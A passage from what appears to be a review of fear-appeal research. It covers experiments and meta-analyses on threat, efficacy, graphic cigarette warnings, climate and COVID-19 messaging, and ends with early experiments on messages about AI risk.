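They did not report a direct test of the difference between 0.28 and 0.07. If these were ordinary correlations, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.01 to 0.4, so it would be barely significant. The bend of a fitted curve is usually harder to estimate precisely than an ordinary score.

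Shen and Dillard's fitted curves also misdescribe the students' actual ratings. They report that fear rose and fell among students who were afraid of needles, but rose and then hardly fell among the rest. They admit that one would expect the opposite, since a recommendation to have an injection should reassure people who don't mind needles. According to their equations, fear fell after the recommendation by 0.34 points in one group and 0.03 in the other. Yet the average for all the students fell by 0.76, which is impossible if neither group's fear fell by more than 0.34. The apparent lack of relief in the less fearful group may therefore be a product of the model.

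### Later studies of the curve

The bend in a person's fear curve has predicted persuasion again in several larger or differently designed studies. In *Threat appeals and persuasion* (2016), a peaked curve predicted an increase in people's intention to floss, while a flatter curve did not. How strongly people tend to react to signs of danger made no difference to how well the curves predicted persuasion, so the study doesn't support the idea that anxious people need a different pattern of fear to be persuaded.

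Dillard and colleagues asked 418 people to read a message recommending screening for colorectal cancer. The curve of their fear over time predicted their intention to have a colonoscopy. What the message said about the reader's likelihood of getting the disease and the effectiveness of screening also appeared to affect intention through this curve, but what it said about severity and self-efficacy did not. The link with the effectiveness of screening fits the drive model better than the flu data did.

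*Threat Appeals*, the study of 259 people that reported both a rising line and an inverted U, also concerned colonoscopies. The two results are less contradictory than they sound, because both can reflect the same differences in peak fear. Suppose everyone's fear starts and ends at 0.5, and people with higher peaks are more persuaded. Peaks of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 above the starting level, so a higher peak also means a sharper inverted U. Comparing the peaks would show that more fear goes with more persuasion, and comparing the curves would show that a sharper inverted U does too.

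Shen's *Putting the Fear Back Again (and Within Individuals)* (2017), an experiment on tobacco warning labels with 454 participants, provides the best evidence that the path of a person's fear matters. Fear that rose and then fell (an inverted-U curve) was associated with more persuasion and fewer maladaptive responses. The linear part of the path had the opposite associations, so the more steadily a person's fear climbed, the more likely the label was to fail. A high peak alone can't explain this pattern, which looks like the defensive avoidance that the drive model predicts.

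But researchers didn't assign how each person's fear rose or fell. Someone who decides while reading the leaflet to go to the clinic on Tuesday may feel less afraid because she has decided. Her fear would then fall because the message had persuaded her. A smoker who has no intention of quitting might stay tense because he hasn't made such a decision. When researchers measure attitudes only at the end, growth-curve analysis can't show whether a fall in fear led to persuasion or resulted from it.

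Asking people about their fear halfway through a message might also change how they respond to it. A student who has just ticked "afraid" may read the recommendation more attentively, or may realise that the researchers expect her fear to fall. Dillard and colleagues tested for such effects in their screening study and judged them negligible, which is reassuring for short written messages. A more serious limitation is that the growth-curve studies come from a small group of researchers around Dillard and Shen. The flu, flossing and 418-person screening studies measured attitudes or intentions, not whether people got vaccinated, flossed or had a colonoscopy.

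### A path through time is not a dose

Janis's inverted U shows how persuasion changes with the amount of fear, whereas the within-person curve shows how one reader's fear changes over time. The within-person curve falls because the reader feels calmer by the end of the leaflet. So even if every reader's fear followed an inverted U, this would not mean that a harsher leaflet persuades fewer people.

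If anything, the growth-curve results suggest that the harsher leaflet would persuade more. Suppose the clinic adds a photograph that raises Ana's peak from 3 to 4, and the recommendation still calms her to 1. Her bend increases from 2.25 to 3.25, so if a larger bend goes with more persuasion, the photograph should help. Even Ben's bend would increase, from 1.25 to 1.75, if the photograph raised both his peak and his final fear to 4. The drive model would predict a problem for Ben because the recommendation doesn't reduce his fear, but the bend doesn't show this.

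The flu study didn't reach the levels of fear where a limit would probably appear, either. Peak fear averaged 1.30 on a scale that ran to 4, and within that range higher peaks went with stronger intentions. Dillard doesn't treat the curve as a limit on how frightening a message should be. He and Li recommended more frightening health messages in their SPSP article, after most of these studies had appeared.

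### Experiments that change the emotional ending

Researchers can test whether relief makes a frightening message more persuasive by randomly assigning people to endings that do or don't relieve the fear, then comparing how many accept the message. Without random assignment, people might relax because they have already made up their minds.

Siegenthaler, Ort and Fahr (2021), in *The influence of valence shifts in fear appeals on message processing*, tracked how people in Switzerland felt during a two-minute video about stress at work. Participants moved a slider between "unpleasant" and "pleasant" as they watched, and 72% said afterwards that using it was not disruptive. Everyone saw the same frightening first half. The second half gave everyone the same advice, such as sleeping enough and silencing one's phone, but with joyful music and bright colours for some people and frightening music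 and dark images for others.

The brighter ending improved people's feelings as intended, raising their ratings by 14.5 points out of 100 between the two halves, compared with 2.4 for the darker ending. But the correlation between the ending people saw and their intention to follow the advice was only 0.05, which chance could easily produce in a sample of 252 people, some with missing data. Siegenthaler and colleagues did find an indirect effect of 0.09 points on a five-point scale among people under high stress, for whom a more positive shift went with more confidence in the advice, and more confidence went with stronger intentions. They concluded that happier endings can improve health messages, but their results are more consistent with a benefit that is small, limited to some people, or absent. The slider also measured pleasantness rather than fear, so a viewer could have felt less afraid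 without moving it much.

Other recent studies suggest that a change in emotion does not persuade by itself. *Quantifying Emotional Flow* (2023) tracked fear and hope in 620 Americans who read a message against sugary drinks. The changes in emotion predicted the message's effects only when fear and hope both varied markedly. If this holds up, readers whose fear subsides may be more persuaded if they also become hopeful, but may not be if they become indifferent. Again, however, the researchers observed people's emotional changes rather than assigning them.

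*Awesome, Awful* (2024) compared environmental messages that shifted from one emotion to another with messages that kept to one emotion. The shifting messages were more poignant, but overall they did not increase people's support for policies or their intention to share the message.

In *Emotional Flow in Vaccine Communication*, Lee, Martinez and Bolls (2026) showed 86 students videos about COVID-19 vaccination while recording their heart rate, skin conductance and frowning muscle activity. Videos that shifted between positive and negative content engaged the students more than consistently positive ones, but also made them more sceptical and less favourable to their university's vaccination policy. Every video without a shift was positive, so the scepticism may have come from the negative content rather than the shift. Testing relief would also have required a video that was frightening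 throughout.

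## Experiments that vary threat and efficacy together

In both the drive model and Witte's extended parallel process model, how much fear is too much depends on efficacy, meaning whether people think they can do something about the danger. If so, averaging results across readers who feel helpless and readers who feel confident could hide the threshold. Researchers have tested this by varying threat and efficacy in the same experiment. They have found that threat persuades people much less when efficacy is low, and perhaps not at all, but they have not found a level of threat at which it starts to backfire.

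### The two-by-two design

Suppose the clinic prints four flu leaflets. Two describe flu mildly and two harshly. In each pair, one leaflet says that the vaccine works well and is free on campus (high efficacy), while the other says that it often fails and that the clinic is hard to get to (low efficacy). The clinic gives each leaflet to 100 students and counts how many get vaccinated. The table shows four invented outcomes, which differ in how the harsher description affects vaccination when efficacy is low.

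| Harsher account, when efficacy is low | Low efficacy, mild | Low efficacy, harsh | High efficacy, mild | High efficacy, harsh | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps as much | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Helps less | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| Makes no difference | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Hurts | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 |

The interaction is the gain from the harsher account at high efficacy minus the gain at low efficacy. In the bottom row, that is 10 − (−10) = 20. Three of the four rows have an interaction, but the harsher account backfires in only one of them. So a researcher who finds an interaction still has to compare the two low-efficacy groups before concluding that fear backfires on people who feel helpless.

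### Six experiments that measured behaviour

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found only six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did, not just what they thought or planned. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that campaigners should use threats only if pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

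"Only" is a strong word for six studies, and the two missing effects can't both be zero. Start with the people who received high threat and high efficacy. Removing the threat costs 0.31 and removing the efficacy costs 0.71, so people with efficacy alone did 0.40 better than people with threat alone. If efficacy made no difference at low threat, then threat must have reduced the recommended behaviour by 0.40 at low efficacy. If threat made no difference at low efficacy, then efficacy must have added 0.40 at low threat. (Averages from several studies don't add up exactly, but a gap this large needs some explanation.)

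*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) reports that the overall effect of threat on behaviour in the same meta-analysis was 0.11, which was not statistically significant. If 0.11 is the average of the effects at high and low efficacy, and the effect at high efficacy was 0.31, then the effect at low efficacy was about 2 × 0.11 − 0.31 = −0.09. This suggests that threat did no good when efficacy was low, but there were far too few experiments to show that it did harm.

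### Why the 2015 meta-analysis disagrees

Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 in the 92 samples whose frightening message included an efficacy statement (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.55), and 0.21 in the 154 samples whose message did not (0.13 to 0.29). They concluded that fear appeals work less well without efficacy statements but do not backfire, as their weak hypothesis predicts.

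One possible reason for the disagreement is that most of the 246 samples measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. Of the 54 articles on vaccination that Limbu and Huhmann reviewed, only one measured behaviour. In that study, a flipchart with a fear appeal led to no more tetanus vaccinations than one without.

A more important difference is that Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded each message's statements about efficacy but not its readers' beliefs about it. A flu leaflet with no efficacy statement will still reach students who know that the vaccine works and where to get it. The 154 samples therefore probably included many confident readers, whereas an experimenter using a two-by-two design tries to make some readers less confident.

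An experiment designed to vary threat and efficacy may barely change either. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment with about 370 people in which the high-efficacy article raised self-efficacy by only a quarter of a standard deviation and left response efficacy unchanged. The high-threat article raised perceived threat by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Intentions did not rise with threat, but the groups' beliefs differed too little for the experiment to show much about how threat and efficacy combine.

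The 2015 meta-analysis's list of samples allows a fairer comparison, because it contains 21 pairs in which the same researchers tested threat with more efficacy and with less. Threat had a larger effect with more efficacy in 18 of the 21 pairs. Its simple average effect was 0.58 with more efficacy and 0.08 with less (95% confidence interval about −0.16 to 0.32). In the seven pairs that included some measure of behaviour, the averages were 0.80 and 0.14. This pattern is similar, so the choice of outcome is probably not the main reason the two meta-analyses disagree. When experimenters vary efficacy themselves, the results from the larger collection of studies are nearly the same as those from the six.

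### Leaving efficacy out and denying it

"Less efficacy" can mean either omitting reassurance or telling people that the recommended action is ineffective or difficult. Smerecnik and Ruiter took the second approach in a 2010 experiment on HIV, telling one group that condoms prevent infection and another that infection is possible even with a condom. Judging by Tannenbaum and colleagues' labels, five of the 21 pairs compared an efficacy message with none, and the other 16 compared higher with lower efficacy.

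| Message with less efficacy | Pairs | Average effect of threat with less efficacy | Average effect of threat with more efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left efficacy out | 5 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Described lower efficacy | 16 | −0.07 | 0.58 |

Threat seems to have worked about as well when the message didn't mention efficacy, and not at all when it cast doubt on the remedy. The first result is uncertain because the estimate of 0.57 comes from five pairs, and its confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 1.29. The estimate of −0.07 for messages that cast doubt on the remedy is more precise (−0.29 to 0.15). It is consistent with a small loss or gain, but not with the large backfire that some warnings about fear appeals suggest.

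The worst result among the 16 is −0.78, but it comes from only 10 people. The next worst is −0.60, from an experiment by Smalec and Klingle that urged people with bulimia to seek help. The low-efficacy version warned them that admitting the problem to a stranger would probably be difficult. When the message called this easy instead, the effect of threat was 1.40. Each of these two figures comes from only 22 people, so the −0.60 could easily be chance, but this is the sort of case where one would most expect fear to do harm.

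Bigsby and Albarracín made the same distinction across 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people, and counted only intentions and behaviour. When frightening messages disparaged the recommended action, the average effect was 0.23 if they called it ineffective, 0.09 if they called it difficult, and 0.17 if they did both. Bigsby and Albarracín had expected these messages to do worse than the comparison messages. The published confidence intervals are too narrow. For example, the interval given for the 0.23 is 0.19 to 0.28, but with 1,311 people it can't be narrower than about 0.12 to 0.34. Even so, these averages make it harder to argue that threat usually backfires when efficacy is low.

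Bigsby and Albarracín also ran a selection model, the check for publication bias that Tannenbaum and colleagues had not reported. The adjustment hardly changed the average effect of fear appeals, which was 0.25 before and 0.24 to 0.25 after.

### Whether the action works, or whether people can do it

In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, frightening messages did better if they explained that the recommended action works, known as response efficacy (0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't mention this). Telling people that they could carry out the action, known as self-efficacy, made no detectable difference (0.29 compared with 0.31). Bigsby and Albarracín advise campaigners to always include response efficacy. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a 2014 review by Ruiter and colleagues, had concluded nearly the opposite, that information about coping matters more than threat and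 that self-efficacy matters especially.

The experiments can't settle this, because researchers have almost always raised or lowered both kinds of efficacy together. Only one of the 84 articles that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed reported an experiment that varied them separately. In it, Wurtele and Maddux had women read messages about exercise. Some read that people have a built-in urge to be active, and some that exercise prevents heart attacks. Threat had its largest effect (1.42) on women who read neither statement and no effect (−0.11) on those who read only about the urge to be active. No theory of fear appeals predicts this pattern, and 40 women per figure is too small a sample to justify a new one.

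The evidence that efficacy as a whole matters is stronger. In 19 comparisons where researchers varied efficacy within frightening messages, the version with more efficacy did better by 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found for behaviour. By comparison, a harsher message beats a milder one by only about 0.25. But some of the weaker messages in these experiments told people that the remedy was useless, which a clinic's leaflet would not do. Adding a reassuring sentence to an ordinary leaflet is therefore likely to produce a smaller gain.

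### The 2018 exchange

The dispute became heated when Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (*Health Psychology Review*) that fear appeals change behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances". They would accept only experiments that measure behaviour and randomly assign people to a threatening or non-threatening message at both high and low efficacy. By that standard, they found no good evidence that fear appeals work, and they accused other health psychologists of promoting them anyway.

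The journal published seven replies. White and Albarracín argued in their title that fear appeals "do change behavior in experimental laboratory studies". Albarracín had worked on the 2015 meta-analysis. Borland reversed the wording of the original title to accuse Kok and colleagues of misinterpreting theory and ignoring evidence. In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, Malouff (2018) agreed with them that experiments are a good way to establish causes and that behaviour is the most important outcome, but disputed their claims about how researchers can show causation and how little self-efficacy smokers have.

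Kok and colleagues are right that researchers have to vary both threat and efficacy to learn whether efficacy changes the effect of threat. But that standard is wrong for testing whether a frightening message works on a particular group of people. For that, researchers only need to assign the message at random, because the result already reflects however much efficacy those people have. Such an experiment can't explain why the message worked, but that is no reason to disregard it. Kok and colleagues would have a stronger argument if they said the result may not carry over to a less confident audience, since well over half of the samples in the 2015 meta-analysis were university students.

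Peters, Ruiter and colleagues (2018) replied in *Towards consensus on fear appeals*. They conceded that the title of their earlier article had been controversial and listed points on which everyone agreed. The main one was that threats have "at best small effects" on people with low efficacy, unless something else in the campaign raises it. They acknowledged that the two sides still disagreed about whether threats do nothing, help a little, or backfire when efficacy stays low.

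The consensus may be narrower than that. In the three replies quoted to illustrate it, respondents said that people are more likely to act if they feel able to, and that warnings would probably work better with a self-efficacy message. Someone could believe both and still think that threats alone have a worthwhile effect.

### Graphic warnings on cigarette packs

Much of the exchange concerned cigarette packs. Canada required pictorial warnings in 2000, and more than 100 countries have followed, according to *Testing Cessation Messages for Cigarette Package Inserts*. Critics of the warnings, as Malouff summarises their case, argue that no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals work without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. If fear can't work without self-efficacy and smokers lack it, frightening pictures should not help them quit.

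*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that pictorial warnings did better than text warnings on 12 of 17 outcomes, including attention, emotional reactions and intentions to quit. But intending to quit is much easier than quitting, and the same article mentions a systematic review of mostly observational studies of smoking behaviour that found no evidence that the pictures worked.

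The best evidence on quitting comes from a trial that Noel Brewer and colleagues published in 2016. For four weeks, they put either pictorial or text warnings on the packs of 2,149 American smokers. Forty per cent of the smokers with pictures tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text (d of roughly 0.14). By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking (d of roughly 0.23). The pictures were on the front and back of the pack and the text was on the side, so some of the benefit may have come from the pictures being harder to overlook. The trial also lasted only a month, and *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* includes a study of smokers in Australia, Canada and Britain in which the impact of warnings faded over time.

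*Change of risk behaviour in young people* reports that Kok and colleagues did not find such results convincing, because the studies had not taken smokers' self-efficacy into account. That omission limits what the trial can show about theory, since the pictures may have helped only the smokers who were confident they could quit. But a government choosing a warning for every pack needs to know its effect across all smokers, and on average the pictures helped.

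Wong and Cappella's experiment with smokers shows why the theoretical objection still deserves attention. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated that a more threatening message had almost no effect on intentions to quit when efficacy was low (−0.01, 277 people) and a large effect when it was high (0.81, 278 people). This result is compatible with Brewer's trial if ordinary smokers are neither as helpless as Kok and colleagues suppose nor as confident as the people in Wong and Cappella's high-efficacy groups.

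Sorting smokers by how confident they already are that they can quit would be a poor substitute for varying efficacy experimentally. Romer, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Desire versus Efficacy in Smokers’ Paradoxical Reactions to Pictorial Health Warnings*, proposed that smokers who feel less able to quit tend to want to quit more. If so, confident and unconfident smokers would also differ in how much they want to quit, and the effects of the two differences could cancel out.

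Canada's solution was to put leaflets inside cigarette packs with advice on how to quit and the benefits of quitting. *Exploring the impact of efficacy messages on cessation-related outcomes* cites observational studies that link these inserts to higher self-efficacy, more attempts to quit and longer-lasting success. Smokers who already plan to quit may be the most likely to read the leaflets, so these studies probably overstate the benefit. Still, the inserts are cheap, and neither side in the 2018 exchange had any reason to oppose them.

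### Does low efficacy create a threshold?

Low efficacy could make a message less persuasive at every level of threat, make extra threat less useful, or create a point beyond which extra threat does harm. The six experiments on behaviour suggest that it does the first two. The published results imply effects of about −0.09 for high threat alone, 0.31 for high efficacy alone and 0.62 for both, compared with low threat and low efficacy. The estimate for efficacy alone is the least certain, since Peters and colleagues found no significant effect of efficacy at low threat.

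Experiments that compare only two levels of threat could miss a threshold at low efficacy, because persuasion that rises and then falls could look flat. Chu's roundworm experiment had three levels of threat at each level of efficacy. Its results for the weak drug contradicted the idea of a threshold, but one odd group of children makes them hard to trust. So researchers have neither shown nor ruled out such a threshold in people who feel helpless.

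## Frightening messages about climate change and pandemics

Researchers have tested alarming messages about climate change and COVID-19 on tens of thousands of people. One message made people much more willing to share climate information, but the messages did little or nothing to increase support for policies. These results are more relevant to warnings about humanity's future than experiments on tooth decay are, because people can't escape a shared danger on their own.

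### Why shared dangers are different

In the calculation based on Rogers's theory, a flu vaccination spared the student one day of misery on average. Suppose that climate change has a 1 in 2 chance of causing her 1,000 days of misery, and that giving up flying would reduce this harm by one part in 10 billion. Giving up flying would then spare her 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.0000000001 days of misery, or about four thousandths of a second. A leaflet that made climate change sound twice as bad would raise this to nine thousandths, which would still give her no reason to stop flying.

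A harsher leaflet could still give her a reason to act if she cares about other people, because sparing 8 billion people the same amount would prevent about 400 days of misery in total. Unlike a tetanus booklet, though, it would have to rely on her concern for others.

In Witte's model, a huge threat combined with a nearly useless remedy should push people past the critical point, where they deny the danger or stop thinking about it. Campaigners can avoid this by asking for something that would work if enough people did it, such as supporting a law. One person's support also makes little difference, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up flying.

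How people react to a frightening message can also depend on what it asks them to do. *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* reports an experiment that varied the level of threat and whether the message called for individual or policy solutions. Calls for individual solutions provoked more reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is restricting their freedom. A thesis, *Climate Catastrophe*, proposes that milder messages are better for encouraging household energy saving and harsher ones for encouraging protests and petitions. If so, political messages should be more frightening than research on personal health would suggest.

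Climate change also differs from flu because much of its harm is decades away, and some people doubt that it will happen. COVID-19 falls in between. It could make people ill within days, and staying at home protected them as well as others, but controlling the pandemic still depended on what other people and governments did.

### The 63-country climate tournament

The largest experiment on a frightening climate message tested it alongside 10 other ways of encouraging climate action. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

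One intervention was a "doom and gloom" text with pictures. It said that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". People in this group also rated their emotions before and after reading.

Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change, support for nine policies, and willingness to share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could search pages of numbers for particular combinations, and each page they completed meant one real tree would be planted, up to a total of eight.

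| Outcome | Effect of the doom text | Best result from any intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | None detected | 2.3% higher |
| Support for climate policies | None detected | 2.6% higher |
| Willingness to share the post | 12.1% higher | 12.1% higher (the doom text) |
| Trees planted | Lower | No improvement |

The increase in sharing is well established, with a 94% credible region of 9.8% to 14.6%. (If the statistical model is right, there is a 94% chance that the true value lies in this range.) The researchers wrote in Scientific American that the doom text had no effect on belief or policy support. A campaigner who wanted a carbon tax therefore couldn't judge the text by how many people shared it.

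Fear may not explain the drop in tree planting. Three other interventions also seemed to reduce it, including a cheerful appeal to work together and writing a letter to a future generation. The interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. The control group could leave its Dickens passage after 10 seconds. People who had already spent several minutes on a survey may have had less patience for searching through numbers.

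Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took. After this adjustment, some of the losses remained and five interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but the doom text was not one of the five. They suggest that messages about the scale of climate change may make planting a few trees seem futile. That fits the theory about shared dangers, but the experiment can't distinguish a sense of futility from fatigue, which a control text as long as the doom text would have helped to do.

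The tournament also provides some evidence of a true backfire. Among people with low to moderate belief in climate change (up to about 65 on a 100-point scale), the doom text appeared to reduce policy support below that of the control group. But the researchers estimated these beliefs from answers given after the text, without measuring them beforehand. Their model also assumed that each intervention's effect changed steadily with belief. If the doom text had no effect at the average belief of about 86 and worked better on stronger believers, the model would show a loss of support among sceptics even with little direct evidence about them.

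Another large experiment, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), tested 10 messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. Their effects varied little between supporters of different parties, which gives less reason to expect sceptics to react differently. None increased donations to environmental causes. Since it is hard for any short message to change actions that take money or effort, the doom text's failure to increase tree planting is weak evidence about fear in particular.

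### Feeling worse and doing more

In *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, Spampatti and Doell analysed the 5,167 participants who read the doom text and found that their fear, anxiety, anger, guilt and depression all rose after reading. Participants with higher scores for these emotions also scored higher on every outcome, including tree planting.

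This result is compatible with the tournament, in which the same text reduced tree planting, because Spampatti and Doell compared readers of the text with one another, while the tournament compared them with people who had read Dickens. Someone who cares a lot about the climate is likely both to find the text upsetting and to search more pages of numbers. Even if the text slightly discouraged everybody, the most upset readers could still plant the most trees. So the link between emotion and action doesn't show that a more upsetting text would lead to more action.

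The same problem affects a recent finding that seems to support the inverted U. For *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, Gradidge (2026) had 418 people in the United Kingdom rate 10 emotions they were feeling at the time. Those who felt more fear tended to support climate policies more, while those who felt more dread tended to support them less. Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions* describes dread as intense fear with a sense of inevitability, and interprets the results as fitting earlier suggestions that too much fear makes people disengage.

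That sense of inevitability could explain the result even if there is no point past which fear backfires. People who think disaster is inevitable have little reason to support a policy meant to prevent it, however calm they are. The study also measured people's general mood, not their reaction to a climate message.

### COVID-19 messages that raised anxiety

The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run studies together, tested a milder way of making a message worrying. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (Dorison, Coles and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 15,929 people in 84 countries, surveyed between April and September 2020.

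Everyone read the same four recommendations, including staying at home and wearing a mask. One group read that there was "so much to gain" and that following the steps could protect them and others. The other group read that there was "so much to lose" and that not following the steps could endanger them and others. Positive numbers in the table mean the loss message produced a higher score.

| Outcome | Effect of the loss message (d) | 95% confidence interval |
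|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| Intention to follow the recommendations | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| Support for government measures | 0.03 | 0.002 to 0.06 |
| Support for leaving decisions to individuals | 0.004 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| Seeking more information | −0.008 | −0.02 to 0.004 |

Dorison and colleagues concluded that the loss message made people more anxious for almost no benefit. The sample was large enough to rule out more than a tiny benefit on these measures. Intentions had little room to rise because they averaged 6.47 on a 7-point scale, but support for government measures had more room, at 5.67, and it barely changed either.

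The experiment is less informative about the effect of a much more frightening message. In the 71 samples where Tannenbaum and colleagues could compare fear and persuasion, messages that raised fear by 1.00 raised persuasion by 0.30. If the same ratio held here, the 0.25 increase in anxiety would raise persuasion by only about 0.075. The observed effects on intentions and government measures were both 0.03, with upper limits of 0.07 and 0.06. The loss message therefore did somewhat worse than the earlier research would suggest, but the expected benefit was tiny.

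The experiment also had no group without a message, so it can't show whether either version persuaded anyone or backfired. It doesn't show that fear about COVID-19 was useless either. Most participants had probably seen weeks of alarming news by the spring of 2020, which may be why their intentions were already so high.

It is also hard to judge how much the added anxiety matters. Dorison and colleagues point out that the loss message's effect on anxiety (0.28 points on a 5-point scale) was larger than the difference associated with having been exposed to COVID-19 (0.20 points). But they asked people how anxious the recommendations made them feel while the message was still at the top of the page, and did not check later whether the anxiety lasted. A minute of mild worry would be acceptable if the message worked, but there is no reason to cause it with a message that works no better.

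### The much-cited case against climate fear

People who say that frightening climate messages make the public disengage often cite *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), which has 1,238 citations according to the University of East Anglia's research portal. The article describes two studies, one of responses to pictures of climate change and one of responses to climate "icons", or symbols of what climate change might damage. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole concluded that frightening images attract attention but generally don't get people personally engaged.

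Studies of this kind can help campaigners choose photographs by showing which images people find gripping, remote or overwhelming, but they are much weaker evidence about persuasion. A woman who says a picture of a flooded city makes her feel powerless may still vote for a carbon tax, perhaps partly because of the picture. To test whether the picture persuades, researchers would have to show it to some people and not to others, then compare their votes or at least their support for the tax.

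*The limits of alarm* (Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia, 2026) cites the article for the more specific claim that strong fear appeals can cause a sense of paralysis while more moderate messages may work better. That claim is close to an inverted U, but the article's general conclusion that fear fails to engage people doesn't establish one.

### Climate scenarios from bad to catastrophic

Rodon and colleagues ran an experiment with six levels of severity. In April 2024, they showed about 3,000 people in Spain a graph of global temperatures up to 2100. In the mildest version, temperatures stabilised at 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, with 15% more extreme weather events. In the harshest, they rose by 4°C, with 200% more such events. People then rated their support, from 0 to 10, for state funding of climate policies and for paying higher taxes to fund them.

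Support did not differ significantly between the scenarios for either question. Willingness to pay more tax was slightly higher for the mildest and harshest scenarios than for those in between, the opposite of an inverted U, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. People on the political left and right responded alike.

About 330 people rated each policy after seeing each scenario. Groups of that size give roughly a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 between the mildest and harshest versions, which is the average advantage of a harsher message over a milder one in the 2015 meta-analysis. A difference of 0.1 would usually go undetected. So the experiment is good evidence against a large gain or loss from describing a worse future, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

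The study also varied the severity of the forecasts, but it may have varied fear much less. Rodon and colleagues concede that the forecasts were abstract and that 2100 may have felt too distant to move anyone. In a second survey of about 4,000 people in 2025, they kept the rise at 2.5°C and mentioned a particular hazard, such as floods or heatwaves, but this made no consistent difference either.

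*Fear emotion reduces reported mitigation behavior in adolescents subject to climate change* tested more emotional material, comparing a lecture on climate change with a similar lecture plus frightening video clips. Students who heard only the lecture reported doing more to limit climate change afterwards, but those who also saw the clips reported doing less than the lecture-only group, mainly in reducing their own emissions. The added fear did harm here, though the students reported their own behaviour, as Janis and Feshbach's had. The experiment also concerns personal action, where a frightening account of a shared danger should help least.

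### Adding efficacy to a scientists' warning

A warning about a shared danger might work better if it gives people who feel powerless some reason to think that action could succeed. Markowitz, Slovic and Slovic (2025) tested this in *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of “The 2024 State of the Climate”*, using a real warning from climate scientists. The original ended by saying that "the future of humanity hangs in the balance", while in the revised version it "rests in our capable hands".

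In the first study, with 403 Americans, Democrats who read the revised version were more willing to act and more confident that action could help. The published p-values imply differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. Republicans showed no significant change. The differences among Democrats only just reached significance, and Markowitz and colleagues tested several outcomes in each party, so chance could have produced some of them. The revised version was both less bleak and more encouraging than the original, so the study can't show which change mattered.

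A second study, of 702 people, added a news-style version and a group that read nothing. Markowitz and colleagues concluded from the two studies that the texts did little to change attitudes to climate change. They suspect that another warning makes little difference because people have already heard so much about the subject and hold such settled political views on it.

Other evidence also suggests that feeling able to act matters more than feeling at risk. *Affective integration in climate change communication* reports a study of 464 people who looked at climate pictures. Their intentions to take environmentally friendly actions were strongly linked to how much control they felt they had over those actions (a standardised coefficient of 0.64), less strongly to believing that the actions made a difference (0.27), and hardly at all to perceived risk (0.04). People may plan to do what they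 find easy, so the strong link with control doesn't show that a message about control would change their plans.

### What carries over to other shared dangers

The lesson that applies most widely is to measure the outcome the campaign wants. The doom text did affect sharing, but that effect would have been a poor guide to policy support. This matters for any danger that only governments or companies can remove, because a campaign can attract a lot of attention without gaining support for the law it proposes.

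The doom text's lack of effect on policy support may not generalize as well to warnings about less familiar dangers, such as advanced AI. In the tournament, belief in climate change averaged 85.7 out of 100 and support for climate policies averaged 72.2, so many participants already accepted much of what the text was meant to persuade them of. A warning about a less familiar danger could tell people something new, which gives it more potential to persuade but could also make it seem more far-fetched. Dorison and colleagues likewise recommend testing their loss messages on new issues, where people have not yet made up their minds.

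The pandemic results are a particularly uncertain guide to dangers that call for political action. Someone worried about COVID-19 could immediately make themselves safer by staying at home. A frightened person who can only sign a petition may get less relief from acting, and might either give up or push harder for a government response. The COVID-19 experiment couldn't show which would happen, because it compared two ways of describing steps people could take themselves.

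## Experiments on AI risk messages

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on warnings about AI than on warnings about smoking or the climate. The AI experiments suggest that a few minutes of reading about catastrophic AI risk makes people think a catastrophe is somewhat more likely. It is less clear whether the reading increases support for particular policies, and there is almost no evidence about what people do afterwards. No published experiment appears to have compared three or more versions of an AI warning that differ only in how frightening they are, so the linear, inverted-U and plateau hypotheses remain untested for AI warnings.

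### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

One of the earliest experiments was for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. The student, Johanna, borrowed several questions from 2023 opinion polls and randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

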